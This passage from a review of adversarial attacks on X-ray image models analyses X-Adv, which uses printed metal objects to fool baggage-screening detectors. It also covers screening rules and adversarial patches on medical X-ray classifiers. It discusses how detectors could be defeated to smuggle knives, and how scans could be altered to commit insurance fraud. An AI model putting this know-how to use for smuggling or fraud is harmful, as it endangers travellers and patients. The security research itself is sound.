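A gradient-based search can still fail. Gopalakrishnan and Golland started one from 1,000 random positions, and it found the correct position 745 times. The other runs stopped at positions that no small change could improve. A search for an adversarial shape can get stuck in the same way.

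Shetty and colleagues came closer to X-Adv's method because they used meshes and passed the gradient to the shape itself. They adjusted a model of the human body until its simulated X-ray matched a real image of a pelvis. This reduced the distance between the model and the patient's anatomy, measured at the worst-fitting point, from 47 mm to 29 mm. They note that their simulator ignores scattered photons and gives each material a constant density, simplifications that X-Adv's simulator shares.

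Methods built on simple simulators can still work well on real images. Gopalakrishnan, Chlorogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*, trained a network only on simulated images and refined its estimates with gradients from the simulator. On real pelvic X-rays from six cadavers, the error averaged 2.6 mm and was within 10 mm for 95% of the images. Aligning bones depends mainly on large outlines, but an attack may depend on finer differences in shade.

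X-Adv cites *MeshAdv* but none of this medical work. The two fields seem to have developed similar simulators independently, by making the same physical law differentiable.

### Results on knives and scissors

Liu and colleagues first tested X-Adv digitally, using the simulator to add the objects to existing scans. They used OPIXray, a public collection of 8,885 X-ray images of folding knives, straight knives, utility knives, multi-tool knives and scissors, with 1,776 reserved for testing.

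They attacked four detectors. SSD is a general one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN is the two-stage design that did best in the Durham study. The other two, DOAM and LIM, take their names from modules for X-ray luggage images, which some of the X-Adv researchers had helped to develop. In the main test the attack had full access to the detector it was trying to fool. The scores are mAP:

| Detector | No attack | Unoptimised objects | Mesh baseline | Patch baseline | X-Adv |
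|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 52.77 | 40.91 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 49.49 | 50.19 | 23.33 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 56.36 | 42.04 | 23.05 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 59.60 | 49.69 | 22.46 |

X-Adv lowered the scores of three of the detectors by about 50 points and that of Faster R-CNN by 42. The effect differed by item. SSD's score fell from 92 to 44 for scissors, from 83 to 13 for multi-tool knives, and from 38 to 1 for straight knives, which SSD was poor at finding even without the attack.

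The second column is the control, in which the researchers added objects without optimising their shape or placement. With these objects, SSD lost almost 11 points, a fifth of its total loss under X-Adv, and Faster R-CNN lost 12. Some of the damage therefore comes from adding any such object to the image, although Liu and colleagues write that the unoptimised objects could not successfully attack the detectors.

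The two baselines adapt earlier attacks. The mesh baseline follows *MeshAdv* but uses one fixed colour in place of the thickness curve, so making the object thicker doesn't darken it. The patch baseline applies the toaster sticker's method to the thickness map, changing each pixel's thickness separately. This gives it more freedom than a mesh, which is probably why it did better than the mesh baseline on three of the four detectors. However, the patch baseline doesn't produce a real object.

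Neither baseline searched for the best placement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of X-Adv's shapes. In another of the paper's experiments, X-Adv with a fixed placement reduced DOAM's score only to 51.64, slightly below the mesh baseline's score but above the patch baseline's. The fixed positions may not have been identical in all these tests, but optimising the shape seems to have lowered the score about 16 points below the control's, and the placement search seems to have lowered it by another 29.

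The test also gave the attacker information that a smuggler wouldn't normally have, such as a scan of the packed bag in advance. The researchers optimised the objects on the same scans they used to score the attack, and they knew where the knife was in each one. The objects did retain much of their effect on new images. Objects designed on HiXray, a collection of different items, lowered DOAM's score on OPIXray to 29.40. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers repeated the placement search for the new images.

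The same simulator was used to design and test the objects, so none of these scores could reveal an error in the simulator. Finding one required testing printed objects in a real scanner, which Liu and colleagues tried next.

### A lower score with fewer missed knives

The main version of X-Adv is untargeted. The researchers also tried a targeted version, which pushes the detector to treat everything as background so that it draws no boxes.

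The targeted attack caused more missed items than the untargeted one, 1,632 against 1,274, counting only boxes in which the detector had a confidence of at least 0.8. However, it reduced mAP less, leaving DOAM at 38.82 compared with 23.05 for the untargeted attack. The untargeted attack lowered mAP partly by adding confident false boxes, which reduce precision but would also draw a screener's attention to the bag.

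So a smuggler would prefer the targeted attack, even though it lowers mAP less. Liu and colleagues agree that the targeted version may be more meaningful for security screening. They don't report how many items DOAM missed at that confidence level without an attack, so it's unknown how many misses the attack caused.

### A weaker effect on HiXray

HiXray contains 45,364 images from airport scanners, with eight kinds of item, including laptops, phones, portable chargers, water and cosmetics. Liu and colleagues attacked the roughly 3,200 test images that contain a single prohibited item. SSD's score fell from 63.06 to 33.41, Faster R-CNN's from 66.91 to 39.39, DOAM's from 63.43 to 38.96 and LIM's from 64.84 to 32.53. The average drop was 28 points, compared with 49 on OPIXray. Unoptimised objects alone accounted for 8 of the 28 points.

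The attack barely affected the detection of laptops. SSD's score for them fell from 98 to 95, while its score for one type of portable charger fell from 59 to 11. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop is so much larger than the adversarial objects that the detector still has plenty of evidence. Size can't be the only factor, because cosmetics and water are both fairly small items, yet SSD's score fell from 40 to 1 for cosmetics and only from 74 to 47 for water.

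The detectors scored practically zero on non-metallic lighters even without the attack, so their results on this class don't measure the attack's effect. The class also lowers every average on this collection.

### Does the attack transfer to other detectors?

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues designed objects on each detector and tried them on the other three. These are the mAP scores on OPIXray, rounded to whole numbers, with one row for each detector under attack:

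| Detector attacked | No attack | Objects from SSD | Objects from Faster R-CNN | Objects from DOAM | Objects from LIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72 | 19 | 46 | 36 | 27 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65 | 30 | 23 | 29 | 28 |
| DOAM | 74 | 44 | 55 | 23 | 39 |
| LIM | 73 | 39 | 54 | 40 | 22 |

The detectors averaged 71 without an attack, 22 when the surrogate and target were the same, and 39 when they were different, so the attack kept about two thirds of its effect when transferred. Transfer depended heavily on the surrogate. Objects from LIM reduced SSD to 27, but objects from Faster R-CNN left it at 46. Faster R-CNN was the worst surrogate and the easiest target, since objects from any of the other three detectors reduced it to 30 or below. Transfer was weaker on HiXray, where the average with a different surrogate was 45, only 11 points below the average with unoptimised objects.

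These four detectors are similar because they all use VGG-16 as their backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features for the rest of the detector. The researchers also started all four from weights trained on the same photographs, then trained them on the same X-ray images.

Studies of other image models suggest that attacks transfer more easily when the surrogate and target share a backbone. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports over 20,000 transfer tests on models built from public backbones. Attackers who knew only the backbone's weights did nearly as well as attackers with full access to the model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 60 models that detect AI-generated faces and other fakes, and compares every pair of surrogate and target. Transfer increased when the two shared a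 backbone or training data. Both studies concern digital changes to images, so the size of the effect could differ for physical objects scanned by X-ray.

The X-Adv table therefore probably overstates how well the objects would work on an unrelated detector. It also covers only untargeted attacks, whereas a smuggler wants the detector to miss an item. Huang and colleagues found it hard to make an unfamiliar model produce a chosen wrong label by changing geometry alone. Optimising texture as well improved transfer, but an attacker can't do that in an X-ray image.

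Hossain and colleagues cite X-Adv as evidence that state-of-the-art detectors remain vulnerable. But X-Adv tested neither YOLO models, a family of fast one-stage detectors, nor transformers, and X-ray research has since turned to newer designs, including Hossain and colleagues' own YOLO detector with added transformer components. These newer models may still be vulnerable. In the deepfake study, some models that resisted attacks built with one surrogate failed against attacks built with another, so a tester who tries only one surrogate can miss a weakness.

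## Printed objects tested in a commercial scanner

To test X-Adv outside the simulator, Liu and colleagues printed a set of their optimised objects in metal. They packed the objects into fabric and plastic boxes with scissors or a knife and belongings borrowed from staff and students, such as laptops and headphones. Workers then scanned the boxes on a commercial baggage scanner of a type common in railway stations and airports. The simulator's constants came from a different model of scanner, so the test also gave some indication of whether the simulator works for more than one machine.

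The test set has 80 scans. The researchers designed the objects on one DOAM model, the surrogate, and tested them on a second DOAM, a LIM and a Faster R-CNN, which they had trained on images from the commercial scanner. They call this a black-box test because the attack did not use the three target models. It is an easy black-box test, though, because the same team built the surrogate and the targets, all four models use the VGG-16 backbone, and one target has the same design as the surrogate.

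### How far the scores fell

The researchers placed the printed objects in three ways. First they put them where the attack's search had chosen, then they shifted and rotated them slightly, and finally they placed them at random in the luggage. For comparison, they also used the simulator to add objects to the images by computer. The scores are mAP:

| Detector | No objects | Simulated objects | Printed, placed as optimised | Printed, shifted and rotated | Printed, placed at random |
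|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.35 | 30.28 | 33.16 | 50.97 | 76.17 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.35 | 27.18 | 24.67 | 57.38 | 75.57 |
| LIM | 96.20 | 29.56 | 29.46 | 51.38 | 77.26 |

Liu and colleagues write that the physical attack was weaker than the digital one, but their figures show this clearly only for objects that had moved from their optimised positions. With the objects in those positions, the three detectors averaged 29 for both attacks, and Faster R-CNN did slightly worse with the printed objects than with the simulated ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the simulator is good enough for its purpose, even though it ignores scatter and only approximates colour.

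The scanner test is evidence only for the untargeted attack, because the researchers don't seem to have printed objects from the targeted version. An object meant to stop a detector from drawing any box might work in the simulator but not in a real scanner, much as Xiao and colleagues' meshes rarely caused the intended wrong label in a more realistic renderer.

The effect differed by item, as it had in the simulator. With the printed objects in their optimised positions, the three detectors scored 3 to 11 on utility knives, compared with 83 to 95 without the objects. They still scored 63 to 74 on scissors.

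### What happens when the objects move

On average, the detectors lost 65 points with the objects in their optimised positions, 41 after small shifts and rotations, and 18 with random placement. Small shifts and rotations therefore removed more than a third of the effect, and random placement nearly three quarters.

The optimisation tuned the shape and position for one arrangement of overlapping items, and moving an object changes that arrangement. Outside a laboratory, a bag's contents shift when its owner carries it, and the bag can go onto the belt at any angle. A smuggler also cannot check the result before the security scan.

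The paper gives the shifts in pixels, which suggests that the researchers moved the objects within the image plane. Such movement leaves an object's shadow intact, but tilting changes it because nearly every ray then crosses a different thickness of material. For example, a coin casts a pale disc when lying flat and a dark bar when standing on its edge. The attack's search assumed a view from straight above, and the paper does not test tilting separately.

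The attack depended less on the type of item beside the objects. When the researchers placed the objects next to types of prohibited items they had not used in the design, DOAM scored 45.52, so the attack kept almost 80% of its effect.

The attack's sensitivity to movement is only partly reassuring for checkpoint operators. The detectors still averaged only 53 after the small movements, and a later attack might produce objects that tolerate movement better.

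### The XAD dataset

Liu and colleagues also published a dataset, XAD, so that others can test detectors against printed objects without making any. It has 5,587 images from the same model of scanner, of which 4,537 are training images without adversarial objects. To make the other 1,050, they packed 210 boxes and scanned each one five times, first without adversarial objects and then with more each time. This gives 210 clean images (severity level 0) and 840 adversarial ones (levels 1 to 4).

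A DOAM detector trained on the first part of the dataset had these scores on the second:

| Severity level | mAP |
|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial objects) | 91.74 |
| 1 | 72.98 |
| 2 | 50.10 |
| 3 | 30.83 |
| 4 | 27.50 |

The detector lost about 20 points at each of the first three levels and only about three more at the fourth. This is stronger evidence than the 80 scans because there are more boxes and each is compared with itself. The same knife lies among the same belongings in all five images, so differences in the knife or the clutter can't explain the drop.

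Each step up in severity adds both optimised shapes and metal, and XAD has no matching series of scans with plain metal. It also seems to contain no harmless luggage. The researchers state that every training image shows at least one prohibited item, and the test set has 210 items in 210 boxes. Researchers therefore can't use XAD alone to measure how often the objects would cause a false alarm in a harmless bag. The Durham study's training collections had the same gap.

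### A commercial scanner with academic detectors

In the paper's introduction, Liu and colleagues describe a successful attack on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system", and in the ethics statement they include commercial systems among those that can "still be easily deceived". In the section on the experiment, however, they explain that they could not use the scanner's own detection software because it is a business secret. They instead used a Faster R-CNN that they say is similar, though nobody outside the company can check how similar it is.

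The test therefore supports only the narrower claim that a commercial scanner records the shape of a printed object well enough for the attack to work on academic detectors. This is useful because the simulator could not check the imaging step. But a vendor may have trained its detector on far more images, or the detector may use the raw energy measurements instead of the coloured picture. The transfer tests on OPIXray already showed large differences between surrogates, even among detectors with the same backbone. The objects could be much less effective against commercial software, and the experiment gives no way to estimate by how much.

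The detectors also started from unusually high scores. The researchers trained and tested them on scans from the same model of machine. Without adversarial objects, these detectors averaged 94, compared with 71 for the four detectors in the digital test on OPIXray. A detector that starts at 94 has more points to lose, so the larger drop in the physical test doesn't mean that the printed objects were more powerful than the simulated ones.

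The sample is also small. If the 80 images are spread evenly over the four kinds of item, there are 20 of each, and one missed knife lowers the recall for its class by five points. The paper does not make clear whether each of the three placements had its own 80 scans. If they shared the 80, each score comes from about 27 images. The same few printed objects and the same pool of belongings also recur across the scans, so the scans are not fully independent. Chance can't explain a fall from 94 to 29, but it could easily explain why Faster R-CNN scored six points more than DOAM after the small movements.

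### Was it the shape or the added metal?

The tables of physical test results appear to include no unoptimised printed object as a control. They compare boxes containing optimised metal objects with boxes containing no added objects. Any extra metal can obscure a knife, clutter the image or trigger a false detection, and Gaus and colleagues had already found that detectors sometimes report plain brackets as weapons. Without a control, nobody can tell how much of the 65-point loss is due to the optimised shape.

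The digital test did include such a control, which allows a rough estimate. On OPIXray, unoptimised objects caused 12% of the total drop in score for DOAM, 13% for LIM and 29% for Faster R-CNN. If the shares were the same in the real scanner, plain metal would have lowered the scores by about 7, 9 and 20 points, respectively. The printed objects, randomly placed, lowered them by 15, 19 and 20. Ordinary clutter might therefore explain the whole drop for Faster R-CNN under random placement. The drop with the objects in their optimised positions is far too large for clutter to explain, unless plain metal also does much more damage in the best positions.

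A plain object in a well-chosen position might well raise the detector's error too. X-Adv searches for positions using the plain starting shape and optimises the shape only afterwards, so the search favours places where even an unoptimised object has this effect. The paper reports no score, simulated or printed, for plain objects in those positions. The printed objects are of the same kind in all three physical placements, so the results show that position matters a great deal, but they can't separate its effect from that of shape.

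*SABER* (2025), which describes a physical attack on the detectors of self-driving cars, includes a version of the missing test. The experiment used a plain grey cylinder near a vehicle, then one with an adversarial surface pattern in exactly the same place. The detector worked normally with the plain cylinder but failed to detect the vehicle correctly with the patterned one. The paper gives no success rate for this demonstration, but the comparison rules out the mere presence of a cylinder as the cause. The equivalent for luggage would be to print the starting shape as well, with a similar amount of metal, and scan it in the same positions and boxes as the adversarial object.

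### A low score without a missed knife

Even if the shape caused most of the drop, the scores don't measure how many knives would have gone through unnoticed. The tables for the physical tests contain only mAP, and the untargeted attack counts as successful whenever the detector assigns a wrong label. All four classes in the test are blades, so some of the drop may come from detections labeled as the wrong type of blade, which would still lead a screener to open the bag.

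This kind of confusion can lower the score a lot. Suppose a test has 20 folding knives and 20 straight knives, and an attack makes the detector label them all "straight knife" with similar confidence. The average precision is then 0 for folding knives and about 50 for straight knives, since half of the boxes with that label are wrong. The mAP falls from 100 to 25, close to the scores in the physical test, even though the detector has put a box around every knife.

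Treating all prohibited items as a single class would remove this problem. Gaus and colleagues did this in the bracket test, and Hossain and colleagues did it for their own detector on ordinary scans. That detector found 94% of the items, and 77% of the boxes it drew were correct. Liu and colleagues don't give single-class figures for the printed objects.

Badly placed boxes can have the same effect as wrong labels. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows street scenes in which an adversarial patch brought mAP almost to zero while the detector still drew boxes on every pedestrian. The patch had either split a person's box into several smaller ones or left a box that covered only part of the body. None of these boxes overlapped the true one enough to count as correct, but a car would still have braked. Cao and colleagues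 therefore count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person. Similarly, a box around half a knife would still show a screener where to look.

*BadDet+* (2026) shows that an attack can leave a detector with a very low mAP without making most objects disappear. It deals with backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a certain trigger in the image later makes it fail. One earlier attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to less than 4 but made objects disappear in only 44% of cases. With a second detector, FCOS, the mAP was about 5 and the success rate was 29%. With a third, DINO, the mAP was close to 0 and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

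X-Adv's digital results on OPIXray show the same gap. If each of the 1,776 test images contains one prohibited item, DOAM missed about 72% of the items under the untargeted attack and about 92% under the targeted one. Its mAP was still lower under the untargeted attack (23, against 39 under the targeted one), which also produced extra false boxes.

These percentages probably overstate the danger, because they include any knife that the detector found with a confidence below 0.8. A checkpoint could also act on detections with lower confidence, but it would then have more false alarms.

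Other fields have begun to report misses and false boxes separately. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a paper on radar images, reports both alongside mAP. Its attack made the detector miss 41% of the targets and draw about one false box per image. An older patch method in the same test caused the detector to miss 30% and draw 0.67 false boxes per image. Similar figures for the printed objects would let an airport judge whether the main risk was missed knives or extra bags to search by hand.

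### Disclosure and follow-up work

Liu and colleagues disclosed their results and countermeasures to two companies that provide X-ray screening and to an airport that uses such equipment at a checkpoint. They advised the companies to test their detectors with X-Adv and retrain them on adversarial examples. They advised the airport to pay attention to its use of human inspectors, who they say would still make it difficult to carry a prohibited item through. The paper doesn't name the companies or report results for their detectors.

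The researchers also publicly released their code and XAD. They say this helps defenders, who can use both to retrain their models, but attackers can get the code too.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the physical test or published a later attack that uses printed objects against baggage detectors. Hossain and colleagues cite X-Adv but report no test of their own detector on XAD or any other adversarial object. The evidence that printed objects work in a real scanner therefore still comes from one team, which used one model of scanner and detectors it had trained itself.

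Research on LiDAR suggests that repeating the baggage test could give quite different numbers. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that physical attacks on these sensors are hard to reproduce because laboratories use inconsistent set-ups and different hardware. They propose a standard procedure that does not depend on the device. The most informative second baggage test would use another manufacturer's machine, include plain metal objects in the same positions, and count the knives that no bounding box touches.

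## What an airport checkpoint adds to a single detector

Liu and colleagues' printed objects had to fool one model that used one image of each bag. Many airport scanners scan a bag from two angles or reconstruct it in 3D. Separate software checks for explosives, and staff view images and open bags. Any of these layers could catch an item that a single detector misses. But airports have begun to use software to select which images staff see, which makes the model's errors more serious.

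Cani and colleagues write that the vast majority of X-ray screening relies on a single flat view, but they also include post offices, customs and stadiums. For cabin baggage, however, *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (Wang, Bhowmik and Breckon, 2020) describes scanners with several views as the main type, with airports moving towards computed tomography (CT).

### A second view of the same bag

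A dual-view scanner takes a second picture, often at right angles to the first. X-Adv's loss measures the detector's error only in the view from straight above, so the attack does not optimise the object to cause errors in a side view. From the side, the object also casts a different shadow over different items.

An object optimised for one projection therefore probably loses much of its effect in another. No published experiment seems to have tested printed objects in a dual-view baggage scanner, but printed objects placed at random and Xiao and colleagues' meshes seen from new angles both gave weaker results, which supports this inference.

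The benefit of a second view also depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose it flags a bag if either picture triggers an alarm, and it normally misses a knife in 20% of pictures. If the misses are independent, it misses 4% of knives in both views. An attack that raises the miss rate to 90% in one view and doesn't affect the other would let 18% through, compared with 90% on a single-view machine. Flagging on either picture also causes more false alarms, since a rate of 2% per picture becomes nearly 4% per bag.

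These invented figures overstate the benefit of a second view because they treat misses as independent. In practice, a small blade in dense clutter can be hard to see in both views. An attacker might also optimise one shape for both views, though it would then have to work with two different sets of overlapping items.

There is little public data for testing how much a second X-ray view helps. Cani and colleagues list 15 public datasets but describe only one, DVXray (2024), as having two views of each scan. It contains 32,000 images and 15 kinds of item. Their own comparison of ten detectors used single-view images, so it didn't measure the effect of a second view.

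### How CT separates overlapping items

A CT scanner measures the bag from many directions. For each ray, the attenuation law gives the sum of μ along the path:

−ln(I/I0) = ∫μ ds

A computer then looks for the values of μ, one for each of the millions of small cubes (voxels) that make up the bag, that agree with all these sums. In a slice with only four cells, two across and two down, each row and each column might add up to 1. Metal with a value of 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells would produce these sums, but so would metal in the other two cells. A diagonal ray through the top-left and bottom-right cells distinguishes the two cases, because its sum is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

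*Computed Tomography*, a public guide by the US Transportation Security Administration, describes a 3D image that an officer can rotate through 360 degrees on the screen. According to the guide, computers can automatically detect explosives in these images, and passengers can leave laptops in their bags.

CT should weaken an X-Adv object more than a second view does. The object changes every pixel it shares with the knife in a flat image, but a CT volume gives the knife its own voxels, whose values stay roughly the same whatever lies above or below. The object could still mislead a detector by changing what appears around the knife. This too is an inference, since nobody seems to have published a test of printed adversarial objects in a CT baggage scanner.

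CT detectors may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. They are neural networks with gradients like any other, and printed objects have fooled LiDAR detectors, which also work on 3D data. CT also separates objects imperfectly, because metal can disturb the reconstruction around it.

Explosives detection adds a check that depends less on appearance. Software can use μ for each part of the bag and a second beam energy to search for a material instead of an outline. EU rules require the system to detect explosives regardless of the material's shape, position or orientation, and to raise an alarm when an item prevents it from doing so. An attack that only reshapes a harmless object should have little influence on this check, but the check is for explosives and chemicals and does not cover knives.

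### Weapon detection in CT scans

According to Wang and colleagues, airport CT systems in 2020 did not automatically detect weapons or other non-explosive prohibited items. Their study was an early attempt to detect such items with neural networks. They adapted Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, two of the designs from the Durham bracket test, to look for bottles and handguns in whole bags and draw 3D boxes around them instead of flat ones.

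The best models scored an mAP of about 88 for handguns and 76 for bottles. The best bottle model found 82% of bottles, and about one in five of its detections was false.

The researchers counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.1, rather than the usual 0.5. A somewhat lower threshold is reasonable in three dimensions because the same relative offset reduces the overlap more. A box of the right size that is off by a fifth of its length in each direction scores 0.47 in a flat image and only 0.34 in a volume. A threshold of 0.1 is still generous, but that matters little if an officer will open the bag anyway.

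The samples were small, with 267 scanned bags for handguns and 305 for bottles. The researchers tested on a fifth of each set, so each handgun test had only about 53 bags, though they repeated it with three random splits. All scans came from one scanner model.

Results were much better when the system did not have to find the item in a full bag. When the researchers cut out single items by hand, a classifier correctly identified 97.5% of the handguns and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the other items. Wang and colleagues concluded that detection still had to improve before it could meet operational requirements, and mainly blamed the shortage of training data.

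These figures are out of date. By 2026, authorities in Europe and the United States had tested commercial products for this task. The public European list gives the standard each product met but no detection or false-alarm rates, so it can't be used to compare the products with the 2020 models.

### What software may clear in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image of a cabin bag from ordinary X-ray equipment. Images from explosive detection systems, which include CT scanners, can go to either a screener or approved software that looks for prohibited items. If the software raises an alarm, a screener must resolve it. If a screener is in doubt about a bag, it must be screened again or rejected.

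The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) originally let software replace the screener for both kinds of equipment. The current rule is stricter for ordinary X-ray images, and the amendment in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) did not change that rule. An EU airport using an ordinary X-ray machine like the one in the X-Adv test would therefore need a person to look at every image, whatever the detector reported.

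Laboratories test the software before airports can use it. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities, runs a shared testing programme, described in its *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. The UK contributes to the programme, and TSA joined in June 2025. Each country's authority decides whether to approve the equipment. ECAC states that its own evaluation is neither a certification nor an approval, although companies and the trade press often call it "ECAC certification".

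The Netherlands was the first country to approve such software. Smiths Detection (2024), a scanner manufacturer, announced in October 2024 that the Dutch had approved its software after tests by the research organisation TNO. Its competitor SeeTrue reports that it received Dutch certification in April 2025. The list that ECAC (2026) published in July still had only these two companies' products, first listed in January and April. It is two pages long, while ECAC's (2026) list of explosive detection systems for cabin baggage is 32.

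Both products work with CT scanners and can support "alarm-only" screening, in which an operator sees an image only if the software flags it. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports approval for this use. The approvals don't show how many airports have adopted it.

In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013, updated June 2026) covers explosives detection and other specialised equipment, but conventional X-ray machines need no specific approval.

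### Deployment in the United States

Airport Improvement reported that, around 2021, TSA officers had to review every CT image of a carry-on bag themselves. In a two-week study in Las Vegas, an algorithm flagged scans that might contain a threat, and TSA collected the officers' feedback.

By 2026 the software had moved beyond trials. Pack (2026) reports that TSA certified Smiths Detection's prohibited-item software in August, for use with the company's CT scanners. SeeTrue says that its software was running on some lanes at several US airports before the football World Cup in June.

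The United States described its plans to other governments in *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a paper for a regional meeting of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The paper says automatic detection lets officers "focus on alarmed bags" while people keep control of complex or ambiguous cases. It doesn't specify whether an officer still views the images that raise no alarm.

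In *TSA Modernization*, Sununu (2026) testified for the US airline industry that TSA estimates CT scanners will not reach every checkpoint until fiscal year 2049 at current funding. With enough money, TSA could finish by 2029. Until then, flat images and CT volumes will both remain in use, and results from one won't automatically apply to the other.

### When people see only the alarms

Airports have good reasons to show screeners fewer images. CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports* reports that David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, told Congress that officers might review more than six million images on a busy day and that constant review was very tiring. Airports already use shorter shifts and threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into a real scan to keep operators alert.

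With alarm-only screening, staff in the earlier example of 100,000 subway bags would look at only about 2,850 images and could spend far longer on each.

The drawback is that a weapon without an alarm never reaches a person. Suppose that a detector normally misses 10% of weapons and that an attack raises this to 60%. Suppose also that a person who views an unflagged image misses 20% of the weapons in it, and that every correct alarm leads to a find. With these invented figures, the shares of weapons that get through are:

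| | A person views every image | A person views only alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 10% |
| Attack on the detector | 12% | 60% |

The attack works equally well against the model in both columns, but the person in the first column catches most of what the model misses. A model that works without a person checking for misses therefore needs to be more robust than one that assists a person. A better detector lowers both figures in the top row, but this doesn't help if its accuracy collapses under attack.

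Under alarm-only screening, a false box or a wrong label still sends the image to a screener, so the main danger is an attack designed to prevent any alarm, such as the targeted version of X-Adv.

The table probably overstates how reliable operators are in both columns. Operators may search less carefully when the software raises no alarm, a possibility CASRA's eye-tracking experiment set out to test, and viewing every image would then add less protection. They also don't act on every correct alarm, because of the cry-wolf effect in Huegli's simulation. Both concerns suggest that an operator and a detector are not independent safeguards, since the detector's behaviour affects the operator's.

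The airport association ACI-NA still describes people as central to judging alarms. Its *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* (2026) also says that deep learning helps find threats regardless of shape, orientation or concealment. X-Adv's results on academic detectors are a reason to test that claim with objects designed to fool detectors.

Public documents don't show whether official tests include adversarial objects. The EU regulation leaves the detailed performance requirements to a separate decision. According to the US paper for ICAO, TSA is developing tests of whether algorithms respond to the actual threat or to irrelevant details. TSA also uses physics-based synthetic images to make experiments repeatable. The same approach could cover adversarial objects, but the paper doesn't mention them.

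A vendor that improves its model may need to have it tested again. ECAC's results apply only to the exact configuration the laboratory tested, including the algorithm version, although ECAC can accept changes that don't affect detection. Retraining a detector to resist adversarial objects is meant to affect detection, so it would probably require a new evaluation.

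## Adversarial patches on chest X-rays

There are many more studies of attacks on medical X-ray models than on baggage detectors, but nearly all of the medical attacks change the stored image file. In the best-known study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues used the toaster sticker's technique to optimise patches for chest X-rays and two kinds of medical photograph. They pasted the patches in digitally and never made a physical one.

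### Three classifiers and two attacks

Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on public images: one to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in chest X-rays, one to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, and one to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs.

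The researchers attacked each classifier in two ways. The first was projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the gradient method in many steps, with a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The altered images looked the same as the originals to the researchers. The second was a visible patch that, like the toaster sticker, worked on many images, whereas an attacker using PGD must have the particular image in advance.

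For the black-box versions, they designed each attack on a separately trained ResNet-50 and transferred it. As a control, they took the real images that the model had most confidently given the label the attack was aiming for, made patches from them, and pasted these in at the same size as the optimised patches. These are the classifiers' accuracies:

| Input | Chest X-ray | Retina | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
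| Unaltered images | 94.9% | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| Control patch from a real image | 92.1% | 78.5% | 67.5% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 15.1% | 0.01% | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 0% is much worse than guessing. To reach 0%, the researchers must have pushed diseased images towards "healthy" and healthy ones towards "diseased". A single patch pushes every image towards the same label, so it can't cause an error on an image for which that label is correct.

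Other digital tests found similar weaknesses. Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) compared ten attacks on two networks in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*. The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* describes a single fixed perturbation that fooled pneumonia classifiers more than 80% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that changing one pixel altered the label of some images in nearly every type of medical dataset tested.

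### The control patch did more harm than its accuracy suggests

On chest X-rays, the control patch lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance. Accuracy fell by less than three points, so it understated the patch's effect.

The likely explanation is that few of the test images showed a pneumothorax. If 8 images in 100 show one, a model that always predicts "no pneumothorax" is 92% accurate and never detects the disease. The paper doesn't give the actual proportion, but a model that had lost most of its ability to recognise the disease could still have scored 92.1%.

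With the optimised black-box patch, the AUC was 0.004, meaning the model rated nearly every healthy X-ray as more likely to show a pneumothorax than nearly every diseased one. Pasting in part of another X-ray instead left the model close to guessing. The optimisation clearly mattered, though the gap between 92.1% and 9.7% exaggerates how much.

### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues emphasise money as the motive for an attack. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and the paper cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. One dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Insurers might respond by paying only when a model confirms the diagnosis, and a dishonest clinic could then alter its images to obtain that confirmation. In radiology, a positive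 chest X-ray can justify a more expensive CT scan or biopsy.

A drug company might alter scans taken after treatment so that software underestimates the size of tumours. An insurer might alter mildly positive images to avoid paying for operations.

Submitting another patient's X-ray would be simpler than altering one, but an insurer might detect the swap. Finlayson and colleagues argue that X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones or search for it among past submissions. An adversarially altered X-ray still shows the patient's own anatomy and would pass both checks.

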